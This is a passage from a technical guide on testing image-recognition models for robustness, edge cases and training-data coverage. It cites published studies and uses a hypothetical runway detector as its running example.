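With 100 approaches per cell, the uncertainty is about ±11 points. This interaction is unmistakable at that sample size, but a 5-point interaction would be indistinguishable from noise.

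Interactions like this occur in real networks. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, built a system that renders objects in realistic 3D scenes and lets testers vary position, background, lighting and camera. Their classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at double zoom, but failed when the background was one particular well-lit mountain landscape. Averages over zoom alone or background alone would have hidden this failure.

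Full factorial designs soon have too many combinations to test, so screening designs run a carefully chosen fraction of them to find out which factors matter. The saving has a price, and the four runway tests that covered every pair of distance, sun and visibility levels show it. Give each test the success rates above and assume that distance has no effect at all:

| Test | Distance | Sun | Visibility | Success |
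|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near | ahead | haze | 60% |
| 2 | near | behind | clear | 99% |
| 3 | far | ahead | clear | 98% |
| 4 | far | behind | haze | 97% |

The near tests average 79.5 percent and the far tests 97.5. This 18-point difference could come from distance, from the interaction of sun and haze, or from both. Running the other four combinations would separate the two effects. A screening design is good for choosing which factors to include in a larger test, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a factor is harmless.

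### Altering, rendering and generating pictures

Altering real photographs, as in the haze sweep, is the easiest way to make variants. The variants keep the real runways and clutter, and usually the original labels. But software can only make changes it can calculate from the picture, so it can't recover what a bus's roof looks like from a photograph of its front.

Rendering removes that limit, because the tester starts from a 3D model. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 models of vehicles and street objects and kept the 30 most realistic. The classifier Inception-v3 named them correctly 83 percent of the time from ordinary viewpoints. Alcorn and colleagues then placed the objects at random positions and angles, and for the median object the classifier was right in 3.09 percent of poses.

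That figure is partly due to the range of the test, which included distances at which the objects looked small. The correct answers clustered close to the camera. But small changes also caused errors. Starting from poses that the classifier got right, the smallest forward or backward tilt that produced a mistake was typically about 8 degrees. This was the smallest found among 100 random changes, so the true threshold could be lower.

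In the same experiment, retraining AlexNet on the difficult poses cut its error rate on the 30 objects from 99.7 to 6.7 percent. On seven objects it had not trained on, the rate fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 percent. A developer who fixes the failures found in a test and then repeats the test with the same objects will measure a larger improvement than they would with new objects.

Generative models are the newest source of variants. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns a scene from photographs and can then produce views from new positions, so nobody has to build the 3D model by hand. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (2024) applies this to an underwater vehicle inspecting a wall and a drone inspecting a vehicle. Turbulence can push either craft into unexpected positions. Other generators can turn a sunny street into a snowy one, but they can also remove a pedestrian while adding the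 snow. The original label is then wrong, so someone has to check a sample of the results.

### Passing or failing without a label

Labels can be missing altogether, for example when the company has thousands of hours of flight video that nobody has annotated. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking how two outputs relate to each other. If $T$ is a change to the input and $T'$ the change that should follow in the output, the relation is

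$$f(T(x))=T'(f(x))$$

Shifting a picture 20 pixels to the right should move the detected runway 20 pixels to the right. Mirroring the picture should mirror the detected position, and darkening the picture slightly should leave it unchanged. A tester can check all three without knowing the runway's true position.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test set, ImageNet-P, works on this principle. It contains short sequences in which a picture tilts, brightens or slides a little from frame to frame. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the network changes its answer:

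$$FP=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb I\big[f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

(For noise, they compare each frame with the first one instead.)

If the relation is valid, a violation proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Passing does not prove that either answer is right, because a detector that reports "no runway" for every picture is also consistent under darkening. Relations also have limits. A mirrored picture of a runway still shows a runway, but the number painted on it is reversed.

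### Failures between the test points

Classical designed experiments test a few levels of each factor and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) warned in April 2024 that the responses of AI models may not be smooth, so these designs can miss failures between test points.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, provide good evidence for the warning. They rotated each test picture by up to 30 degrees either way, in steps of 2 degrees, and shifted it by up to 24 pixels. With 31 angles and 25 shifts, every picture had 775 variants. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier when they chose one variant at random and when they chose the worst on the grid:

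| Change | Random variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

A network could get a picture wrong at one angle, right at a larger angle and wrong again at a still larger one. If a detector fails in a single band 2 degrees wide, tests 10 degrees apart have a one in five chance of hitting it.

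Engstrom and colleagues checked whether the pictures had lost too much at the edges. They repeated the test with each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and used a network trained on such canvases. Its accuracy still fell from 73.6 percent to 15.4 percent at the worst grid point.

More recently, *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested Google's Gemini on geometry puzzles. Gemini did nearly as well as people when the shapes were turned by 90 degrees, but worse at other angles and very badly when the angles were random. A tester who tried only 90-degree turns would have missed the drop in performance.

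The warning matters more for individual pictures than for averages. One picture's result can switch repeatedly between success and failure as it rotates, while the success rate over 500 runways changes gradually because different runways fail at different angles. A curve through a few tested levels may therefore summarize average performance fairly. It gives no assurance about any particular runway between those levels, or about the average if many runways share the same weak angle. Testers can reduce the gaps with space-filling designs or with algorithms that choose the next test point, but only a proof covers every input in a region.

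### Results for newer models

At least one model can now recognize objects in unusual poses nearly as well as people can. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed rotated objects to people and networks, with two possible names for each, so guessing would score 50 percent. People scored 98.9 percent with unlimited time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7 and the best vision-only network 70.1. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong, which made the test harder for similar networks. On the rest, the best vision-only network scored 82 percent. GPT-4 and Claude models of that time also lost accuracy on rotated objects.

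Other alterations still cause problems, at least for smaller models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used 133 settings, made up of 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off. The nine models in the main comparison answered 85 to 91 percent of questions correctly on the clean pictures of MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. Most mild alterations lowered their accuracy by a point or less, but the worst setting lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points.

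How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much the models' scores fell. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered them by 8.1. Resizing and warping caused the largest drops. Greater model size didn't prevent large drops either. The largest Qwen model's score fell by 29.4 points in its worst setting, compared with 26.3 for the smallest.

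A small drop can also mean that a model was barely using the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every test without pictures as well, and divided the drop by the advantage that the clean picture had given:

$$RCE=\frac{\text{accuracy with clean picture}-\text{accuracy with altered picture}}{\text{accuracy with clean picture}-\text{accuracy with no picture}}$$

The smallest Qwen model lost at most 7.4 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, and at most 26.3 points on MMBench. The MMMU-Pro loss was larger relative to the benefit of having pictures. Clean pictures had added only 7.1 points there, so the worst alteration removed their whole benefit, compared with 55 percent of it on MMBench. The 7.4-point figure is also unreliable, since it is the worst of 133 results on 532 questions, each uncertain by about 4 points.

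A model can lose points on altered pictures even when it answers correctly. Inverting the colours lowered the MMBench score by 10.1 points, and turning pictures upside down lowered it more than 39 of the 42 strongest graded alterations did. MMBench includes questions about colour and position, and the scoring kept the original answers, so a model that correctly described an inverted red car as cyan would lose the point.

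Testers of language models can vary the wording or the numbers of a question in the same way. Rewording should leave the answer unchanged, which gives a metamorphic relation. Changing the numbers requires a new answer, which a short program can often calculate. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited each of 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One edit left the method of solution intact, and the other made a small change after which the original method no longer worked. On the second set, OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model applied the familiar method anyway, though some of the drop may have occurred because the edited problems were harder. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are out of date, but the test design is still useful when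 the original questions may have leaked into training data.

### Factors nobody thought of

The main objection to varying the input on purpose is that testers vary only the factors they think of. Expert elicitation helps. It uses structured interviews in which pilots, maintenance staff and camera engineers list what has caused trouble before. Screening then lets testers try a long list of factors with relatively few tests. Neither method is likely to reveal a factor that affects a network's performance but not a person's.

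Failures can suggest such factors. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that their classifier was worse at recognising a coffee mug when its inside was visible. They found that the mugs in the training pictures usually contained coffee, so they added liquid to the rendered mug as a new factor. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture of water, milk and coffee at only 20.7 percent of viewpoints. This factor would have been hard to foresee. However, the approach is limited because the clue appeared only after somebody had varied the viewpoint.

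The other objection is that synthetic variants may be unrealistic, so that a network fails because of an artefact or passes because the real condition is harder. Leclerc and colleagues checked their renders against a real room. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, rebuilt them with physical objects and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure matched in 85 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The match was worse for metal objects such as a hammer. This agreement is good enough for finding weaknesses but far too loose for showing that a detector fails less than 1 percent of the time, because the renders gave the wrong result for 15 percent of scenes.

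US defence testers can vary inputs in this way with the *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, which the software company Kitware developed under a CDAO programme. It is for test engineers who must check a supplier's claims without seeing the model's internals or training data. NRTK can simulate changes to the camera, such as focal length and aperture, which ordinary image-editing libraries leave out. These factors have physical units. For example, with a 16 mm lens and pixels 4 micrometres wide, one pixel covers 1.25 metres at a distance of 5 km, so a runway 30 metres wide spans 24 pixels, but it would span only 12 with an 8 mm lens.

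NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes the toolkit's results as "indicative rather than authoritative" and rules out using them for certification or as the only validation of a model. As of February 2026, Kitware had verified that the software calculates its effects correctly and reproducibly, but was still collecting real degraded images to check whether the effects match operational conditions. Kitware also cautions that applying effects one after another may not reproduce conditions in which they occur together.

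That caution applies to haze with a low sun. Real haze scatters sunlight towards the camera and glows most strongly around the sun, so $A$ in the haze formula varies across the picture. Adding uniform haze and then a patch of glare would leave out this variation. A factorial test with such pictures could make the combination look harmless when it is dangerous in real conditions.

Tests on real vehicles can narrow the gap. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a series of tests that starts with altered recordings from cameras and laser scanners. The next steps are to check whether the car's computer can apply the alterations fast enough, and to feed them into the live sensor streams of a moving car. The final experiment trains a driving model on altered data and tests it in real weather. If the training improved the model's performance, that would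 suggest that the synthetic conditions resemble real ones in useful ways, but it wouldn't show that tests under synthetic conditions predict the right failure rate.

To check its simulated failure rate, the runway company needs real flights at matching visibility. In simulated haze at 10 km visibility, the detector found the runway 96 percent of the time. If it finds the runway in 88 of 100 real approaches at the same visibility, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 80 to 94 percent, which excludes the simulated figure. The company should then use the flight result for acceptance and look for what the haze formula left out.

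## Edge cases in the training data

The runway detector performs worst in haze with the sun ahead, and none of the company's 10,000 pictures shows that condition. How much such a gap matters depends on why the condition is missing. Engineers also use several easily confused terms for unusual conditions.

### Edge case, corner case, outlier, novelty

EASA defines these terms relative to the ODD. For the runway detector, the ODD covers distances of 0.5 to 5 km, all sun angles, and visibility of 5 to 20 km.

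| Term | Meaning | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One operating variable takes a rare value inside the ODD | Visibility of 5.2 km, everything else ordinary |
| Corner case | Two or more variables all take rare values inside the ODD | Visibility of 5.2 km with the sun 2 degrees from the line of sight |
| Outlier | At least one variable is outside its range | Visibility of 3 km |
| Novelty | Every listed variable is in range, but an unlisted one should have excluded the picture | A runway under fresh snow, 2 km away in clear air |

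The last example assumes that the designers never meant the detector to work on snow and forgot to list snow as a variable. If they had listed it, the same picture would be an outlier.

EASA also uses the term "inlier" for a wrong value that falls inside the ODD. For example, if someone enters a distance of 3 nautical miles as 3 km, an image taken 5.6 km from the runway enters the dataset with a distance that looks ordinary.

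EASA's definition of a corner case requires every variable involved to have a rare value, so it excludes combinations of common values that rarely occur together. For example, haze and a low sun may each be common in the data but almost never appear together. A network can have too few training examples of either kind of combination, so it is more useful to call both corner cases.

### Rare in the data and rare in use

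A condition occurs at a different frequency in the training data than in use. Training reduces the average error on the training data, so a network can fail completely on a condition that makes up 0.1 percent of that data with almost no increase in its average error.

The number of failures depends on how often the edge case occurs in operation. Suppose the detector fails on 40 percent of approaches in haze with the sun ahead. At an airport where these conditions occur on one approach in 10,000, the detector would fail on 4 approaches per 100,000. At an airport with misty mornings and a runway pointing east, they might occur on one approach in ten, and the detector would fail on 4,000 per 100,000.

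The dangerous conditions are those that are rare in the training data but common in use. This mismatch usually comes from the way people collect data. Test crews prefer good weather, fly in working hours and return to the same few airports, while customers fly whenever their passengers want to travel. A condition that is rare in both the data and use adds little to the overall failure rate, but it still matters if a single failure can destroy the aircraft.

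### What one training example can do

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested a theory that Feldman had proposed earlier. It describes the world as a mixture of many small groups, most of them rare, such as bobsleds seen from above. A network can't do well on a group without seeing at least one member, and many groups have exactly one member in the training data. The training algorithm can't distinguish that single example from a labelling mistake, so it does best by memorising all such examples, mistakes included.

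Feldman and Zhang measure memorisation as the difference that a training picture $x_i$ makes to the network's answer on that same picture:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If networks trained with a training picture label it correctly 95 percent of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15 percent of the time, its memorisation score is 0.80. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is the same difference, measured on the test picture.

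Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 percent of the training pictures. Every picture was in some runs and out of others, so they could estimate all the scores from these runs instead of the millions it would have taken to leave out each picture in turn.

On ImageNet, about 32 percent of training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. In 1,641 pairs, one memorised training picture raised accuracy on one test picture by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, 1,298 of which depended this strongly on only one training picture.

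The clearest result comes from CIFAR-100, where Feldman and Zhang removed the training pictures that belonged to such pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent, but accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. A large drop was expected, because those test pictures were selected for their dependence on the removed ones. Still, they account for nearly all of the overall loss, so the removed pictures were useful for almost nothing else. Some of the effect is leakage, since influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

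Feldman and Zhang infer that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a network, will harm under-represented groups most. The runway company may well have to compress its detector to fit the aircraft's computer. It should then repeat the tests on rare conditions, because performance on them could fall while the average hardly changes.

### Two test pictures

Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 pictures show a runway with broken lights at dusk. A random split that reserves 20 percent for testing puts two of them in the test set on average, and none with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11 percent. If the test set contains two and the detector gets both right, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on its success rate for such pictures is $0.05^{1/2}$, or 22 percent.

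Splitting video correctly makes this worse, because pictures from the same approach have to stay in the same set. If all ten come from one approach, the test set has an 80 percent chance of containing none of them. Otherwise, it contains all ten and the training set has none.

To show at least 95 percent success on the edge case with 95 percent confidence, the company needs 59 independent test pictures of it and no failures. If the edge case appears in one picture in 1,000 and a fifth of the pictures go to the test set, the company would have to collect 295,000 pictures to expect 59 in the test set. Cross-validation would let the company test on all ten of its edge-case pictures, but even ten independent successes would give a lower limit of only 74 percent on the success rate at the same confidence.

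### Sparse regions in the network's features

Before collecting more data, the company has to find out what is missing. One approach needs no list of operating variables. A tester runs every training picture through the network and records the numbers in one of its last layers, called features. Pictures that the network treats alike have features close together. If $r_k(x)$ is the distance from a new picture $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training picture, the density of training data around $x$ is roughly

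$$\hat\rho(x)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(x)^d}$$

where $n$ is the number of training pictures, $d$ the number of features and $V_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1. With two features, a picture five times as far from its neighbours has a density 25 times lower. With 64 features the factor is about $10^{45}$, so the densities themselves mean little and testers mostly use the distances to rank pictures. They can sort thousands of unlabeled pictures from real flights and look at the most isolated ones. This might turn up wet asphalt even if nobody had thought of it.

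EASA describes a simpler version, which is to reduce the data to two or three dimensions with principal component analysis and look for holes in the plot. But a hole may only mean that a condition is impossible, and other points can hide a real gap when the plot leaves out most of the dimensions.

Features can also make a rare training picture look typical if the network that produced them has memorised it. Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training only the last layer of their CIFAR-100 network, using features from a network already trained on all the pictures. Just 38 training pictures then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. The earlier layers had already moved the unusual pictures close to the ordinary ones in their class. Features from a network that did not train on the picture are safer for finding rare pictures.

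### Combinations present in use and absent from training

When the operating variables are known, testers can compare two datasets directly. t-way coverage, the share of possible combinations of $t$ variables that appear in a dataset, has a variant called set-difference combinatorial coverage. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

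$$\text{set difference}=1-\frac{|U\cap R|}{|U|}$$

Here $U$ is the set of t-way combinations in the data encountered in use, and $R$ is the set in the training data. The result is the share of combinations in $U$ that are missing from the training data, so, unlike with ordinary coverage, a high value is bad.

With two levels each for distance, sun and visibility, the company's pictures contain 11 of the 12 possible pairs. Suppose a new airport has only three kinds of approach:

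| Distance | Sun | Visibility | Pairs not already listed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | ahead | haze | near–ahead, near–haze, **ahead–haze** |
| far | ahead | haze | far–ahead, far–haze |
| far | behind | clear | far–behind, far–clear, behind–clear |

Eight pairs occur at the airport, and only ahead–haze is missing from training, so the set difference is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. In the other direction, 4 of the 11 pairs in training, or 36 percent, never occur at the airport. Training on those four is harmless because the detector just won't need it, but the one missing pair could occur in most of the airport's flights. The set difference doesn't reflect this because it counts only whether a pair occurs, not how often. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes work on frequencies as still preliminary.

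The best-known experiment, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), used satellite pictures of California with and without aeroplanes. A network trained on the south of the state did worse in the north, but one trained on the north did not do worse in the south, which was odd because the southern set was about twice as large. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, gives the sizes as 21,151 and 10,849 pictures and describes the pictures by 12 features with three ranges each, which makes 594 possible pairs of ranges from different features. The southern pictures lacked 12 percent of the pairs found in the north, while the northern pictures lacked only 2 percent of those found in the south.

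The explanation is plausible, but one pair of datasets is weak evidence for it. With only two directions to compare, the measure had an even chance of indicating the correct one by chance alone.

In a larger test, Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and scored it on rotated ones. They described each picture by its digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position in a map made by a separate network. A picture counted as uncovered if any two of its values never occurred together in training.

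| Rotation | Covered pictures | Accuracy | Uncovered pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The network consistently did worse on uncovered pictures, so the method is good at identifying difficult tests. It is much less reliable for confirming that a test is easy, since at 45 degrees the network got half of the covered pictures wrong. The overall set difference was no better. As rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent, but the share of the rotated pictures' combinations missing from training stayed between 5 and 10 percent. Only the reverse difference, the share of training combinations missing from the rotated pictures, rose steadily with error. Cody and colleagues found no correlation when they left out the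 map position.

The measure is therefore useful only if the variables are well chosen. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a way to choose them by experiment. They left one combination of conditions out of the training data, trained a new network, and compared its results on test pictures with and without that combination. For satellite pictures of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both missed aircraft and false detections. Season affected only missed aircraft, and the steepness of the camera angle affected neither.

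The right answer belongs among the variables too. Lanus, Lee and Freeman recall a classifier that appeared to tell huskies from wolves but had really learned to detect snow, because its training pictures lacked huskies in snow. Separate totals for animals and weather would not reveal this. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) gives the reason as a formula. The overall share of pictures with condition $k$ is a weighted average over the classes $y$,

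$$\bar a_k=\sum_y p_y\,C_{y,k}$$

where $p_y$ is the share of pictures in class $y$ and $C_{y,k}$ the share of that class with the condition. Suppose half the company's pictures show a runway and 10 percent of all pictures are hazy. Haze could be in 10 percent of each half, or in 20 percent of the runway pictures and none of the others. In the second case, the detector could learn that haze means a runway.

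### Tests built from centroids and boundaries

Some testers want new test cases as well as a list of gaps. Mani, Sankaran and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, borrow three ideas from software testing and apply them to a network's features:

- Equivalence partitioning compares the number of test pictures in each class with an even share.
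- Centroid positioning is the share of a class's test pictures within a set distance of its centroid, the average of its features.
- Boundary conditioning is the share on which the network's confidence is middling, which suggests that they lie near the border with another class. A further version does this for every pair of classes.

The team scored the standard test sets of five image collections with three networks. The more accurate networks placed most of the MNIST digits and house numbers near centroids, so those test sets barely examined the borders. The team then generated new test points by altering the features of existing pictures, and mixed points near centroids with points near boundaries. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the largest generated sets:

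| Collection and network | Original test set | All near centroids | Half and half | All near boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ResNet-20 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.2 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, ResNet-20 | 92.6 | 94.8 | 52.6 | 10.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, VGG-19 | 93.1 | 62.3 | 36.5 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 objects, ResNet-20 | 92.4 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

These large drops in accuracy are hard to interpret. All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing would give 10 percent. The half-and-half scores are just averages of the two columns beside them. The boundary points also start from images the network already classified with low confidence, which makes low accuracy likely.

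Mani and colleagues acknowledge that a generated point may not correspond to a real picture, and that the results are sensitive to the thresholds they chose. They attribute the CIFAR-10 result to blurry thumbnails, but the network classified 92 percent of the original thumbnails correctly, so the generated features were probably unrealistic. The measurements of existing test sets are the more useful part of this work.

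### Is a new picture ever inside the training data?

Engineers often justify trust in a network by saying that it operates within the range of its training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, attack the usual mathematical version of this claim. It says that a network interpolates when a new input $x$ lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, which means that $x$ is a weighted average of them:

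$$x=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

They argue that with more than 100 dimensions this almost surely never happens.

For example, if each picture consists of $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, a new picture lies about $\sqrt d$ from the centre. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training pictures, so the new picture can be in the hull only if some training picture reaches at least as far in the same direction. With three numbers, that distance is about 1.7 standard deviations, and one training picture in 24 reaches it. With 100 numbers, it is 10 standard deviations, and only about one in $10^{23}$ does.

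Real pixels are not independent, but the runway company has a more basic problem, which is that it has only 8,000 training pictures, each made of 786,432 numbers. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when the dimensions outnumber the examples, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data.

One reply is that a network compresses raw pixels into a few features and might interpolate in that feature space. *Over-parameterization* (2022) weakens this reply by reporting that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. But it also calls the extent of extrapolation limited, so a weaker version of the reply could still hold, in which new pictures lie outside the hull but not far outside. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that if networks do well on test pictures that are all outside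 the hull, being outside it is a poor predictor of failure.

A better reply uses named variables. With three variables, 8,000 pictures are enough to fill the space, and somebody can check a claim such as "between 5 and 20 km visibility". But the hull still includes areas with no training data. For example, the line from a training picture with the sun at 5 degrees and 11 km visibility to one with the sun at 60 degrees and 5 km visibility passes through 15 degrees and 9.9 km, in a cell where the company has no pictures. In Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance data, the hull also covered over half of the points from a region they had deliberately emptied.

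A safety case should therefore name the variables and give the number of independent examples in each cell. Even then, a new picture can differ from every example in its cell in some unlisted variable, such as wetness.

### Wrong labels among rare pictures

The most memorised pictures in Feldman and Zhang's study were a mixture of unusual examples, ambiguous examples and labeling mistakes, so automatic cleaning can delete useful examples along with the mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of the company's 8,000 training labels are wrong, and eight training pictures show the broken lights at dusk. A program that deletes the 88 pictures where the network's predictions are furthest from the labels could remove all 80 mistakes and all eight dusk pictures. EASA lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" among the sources of error in data. A person could instead check all 88 pictures in about an hour.

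Labeling mistakes may also be more common in rare pictures, since a runway that is hard for the detector to find in haze is often hard for a person to label.

Even one wrong label in a test set can make a perfect detector appear to fail a requirement that allows no errors. If each label has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a set of 59 has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Such a mistake would lead the company to reject a perfect detector unless somebody checked the label.

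### Filling the gaps

Adding examples should help if they differ from the existing data in a way that affects the network's performance. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) recommends checking this before paying for data. In one check, spam filters were trained on 100 emails, 90 with special characters and 10 from another category, and then with the proportions swapped. Over 100 repetitions of each mix, the filters trained mostly on emails with special characters generally did better on 500 held-out emails. The runway company could run the same comparison with hazy and clear pictures.

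Real examples chosen to fill a gap in the training data can improve a network more than random ones. Lanus and Freeman report that when researchers moved a network to a new geographic area, a small number of local pictures chosen by set difference improved it more than the same number chosen at random. The 2021 experiment used satellite pictures of aeroplanes, so it doesn't show how much today's larger networks would gain.

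The evidence for synthetic examples is more mixed. IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2* found that synthetic satellite pictures helped a detector more with rare aircraft than with common ones, but the lines fitted for this comparison explained only about 8 and 11 percent of the variation between aircraft types. IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1* found that altering the real pictures of rare aircraft worked nearly as well as adding synthetic ones. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment with rendered objects, retraining on strange poses nearly eliminated errors on the same objects but barely helped with new ones, so gains from synthetic examples may not extend to objects missing from the training data.

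EASA accepts synthetic data to complete a dataset but says that the test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic additions where appropriate. This suggests filling the test set first when the flying budget is limited. If the company pays for 100 approaches into the sun in haze, the test set needs at least 59 of them to support a claim of 95 percent success. That leaves at most 41 for training, and synthetic images can supply the rest of the training data.

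## Locating the boundary of acceptable performance

In the haze simulations, the runway detector found 99 percent of runways at 20 km visibility and 60 percent at 5 km. If the company needs 95 percent, the useful tests are near the visibility at which the success rate falls to that level. The company will learn very little from more tests at 5 km or 20 km.

In general, let $x$ be a set of conditions, $f(x)$ the performance surface (here, the success rate under those conditions) and $h$ the lowest acceptable rate, which somebody has to set beforehand. The task is to find

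$$H=\{x: f(x)\ge h\}$$

with as few tests as possible.

With one variable and a success rate that only rises as it increases, bisection is enough to find the boundary. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time narrows 15 km of visibility to within 100 metres in eight steps, while a grid with that spacing has 151 points. With two or more variables, the boundary is a curve or surface with infinitely many points, possibly in several separate pieces, so halving a range can't trace it.

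### Testing every cell of a grid

The most direct method is to divide the space into cells and test each one thoroughly. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) did this for small neural networks that predict whether a physical system will soon become unsafe. One system was a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, described by its angle and speed of rotation. The network had to predict whether the pendulum would tip more than 45 degrees within a time limit. Another system was a model of a nerve cell, also with two variables. Simulation gave the correct answer for any starting state.

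On 10,000 random states, the networks were right 99.99 percent of the time for the pendulum and 99.81 percent for the nerve cell. To locate the mistakes, the researchers divided each space into a 20 by 20 grid and drew 10,000 states in every square, 4 million per system. Most squares had no mistakes. The mistakes clustered along the border between safe and unsafe states. For the nerve cell, the lowest 99 percent confidence limit on accuracy in any square was 95.9 percent, so the error rate there could be about 20 times the average.

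The locations of the mistakes also suggested a repair. Phan and colleagues retrained the nerve-cell network on 31 unsafe states that it had misclassified as safe, which moved its boundary outwards. On 10,000 new states, the number of unsafe states classified as safe fell from 13 to 0, although the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.03 percent. False alarms rose from 9 to 71. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues later named the method in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) and reported accuracies of 99.25 to 99.98 percent on six systems.

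The researchers used the grid only on the two systems with two variables. Their third system, a quadcopter, has seven variables. Dividing each into 20 levels would make 1.28 billion cells, and testing 10,000 states per cell would take 12.8 trillion simulations, or about 400 years at a millisecond each.

Testing only the cells on the border would still take too many tests when there are many variables. In the two-variable grid, a straight border crosses at most 39 of the 400 cells, so at least nine-tenths of the effort went into cells it doesn't cross. But with seven variables, a border that cuts across the whole space passes through at least $20^6$, or 64 million, cells. Testers have to infer the results in most of these from tests elsewhere.

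### Level-set estimation

A Gaussian process makes this inference. It is a probability distribution over curves or surfaces, and it starts from an assumption about how similar performance is under similar conditions. A common choice for the similarity of two conditions is

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the variation in performance and $\ell$ is the distance over which one result remains informative about its surroundings. After some tests with results $\mathbf y$, the process gives a best estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every condition, tested or not:

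$$\mu(x)=\mathbf k(x)^{\!\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k(x)^{\!\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x)$$

Here $K$ holds the similarities among the tested conditions, $\mathbf k(x)$ their similarities to $x$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in a result. These formulas assume an average of zero, so testers first subtract a typical value from the results. The uncertainty $\sigma$ is small near tested conditions and grows with distance from them.

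Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, used these estimates to choose tests near a threshold. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, added a rule for labeling conditions and a rule for stopping. The procedure is a loop:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all results so far.
2. For every condition on a list of candidates, form the interval $\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the search is.
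3. Label a condition acceptable if its whole interval lies above $h$, and unacceptable if the whole interval lies below. Leave the others undecided.
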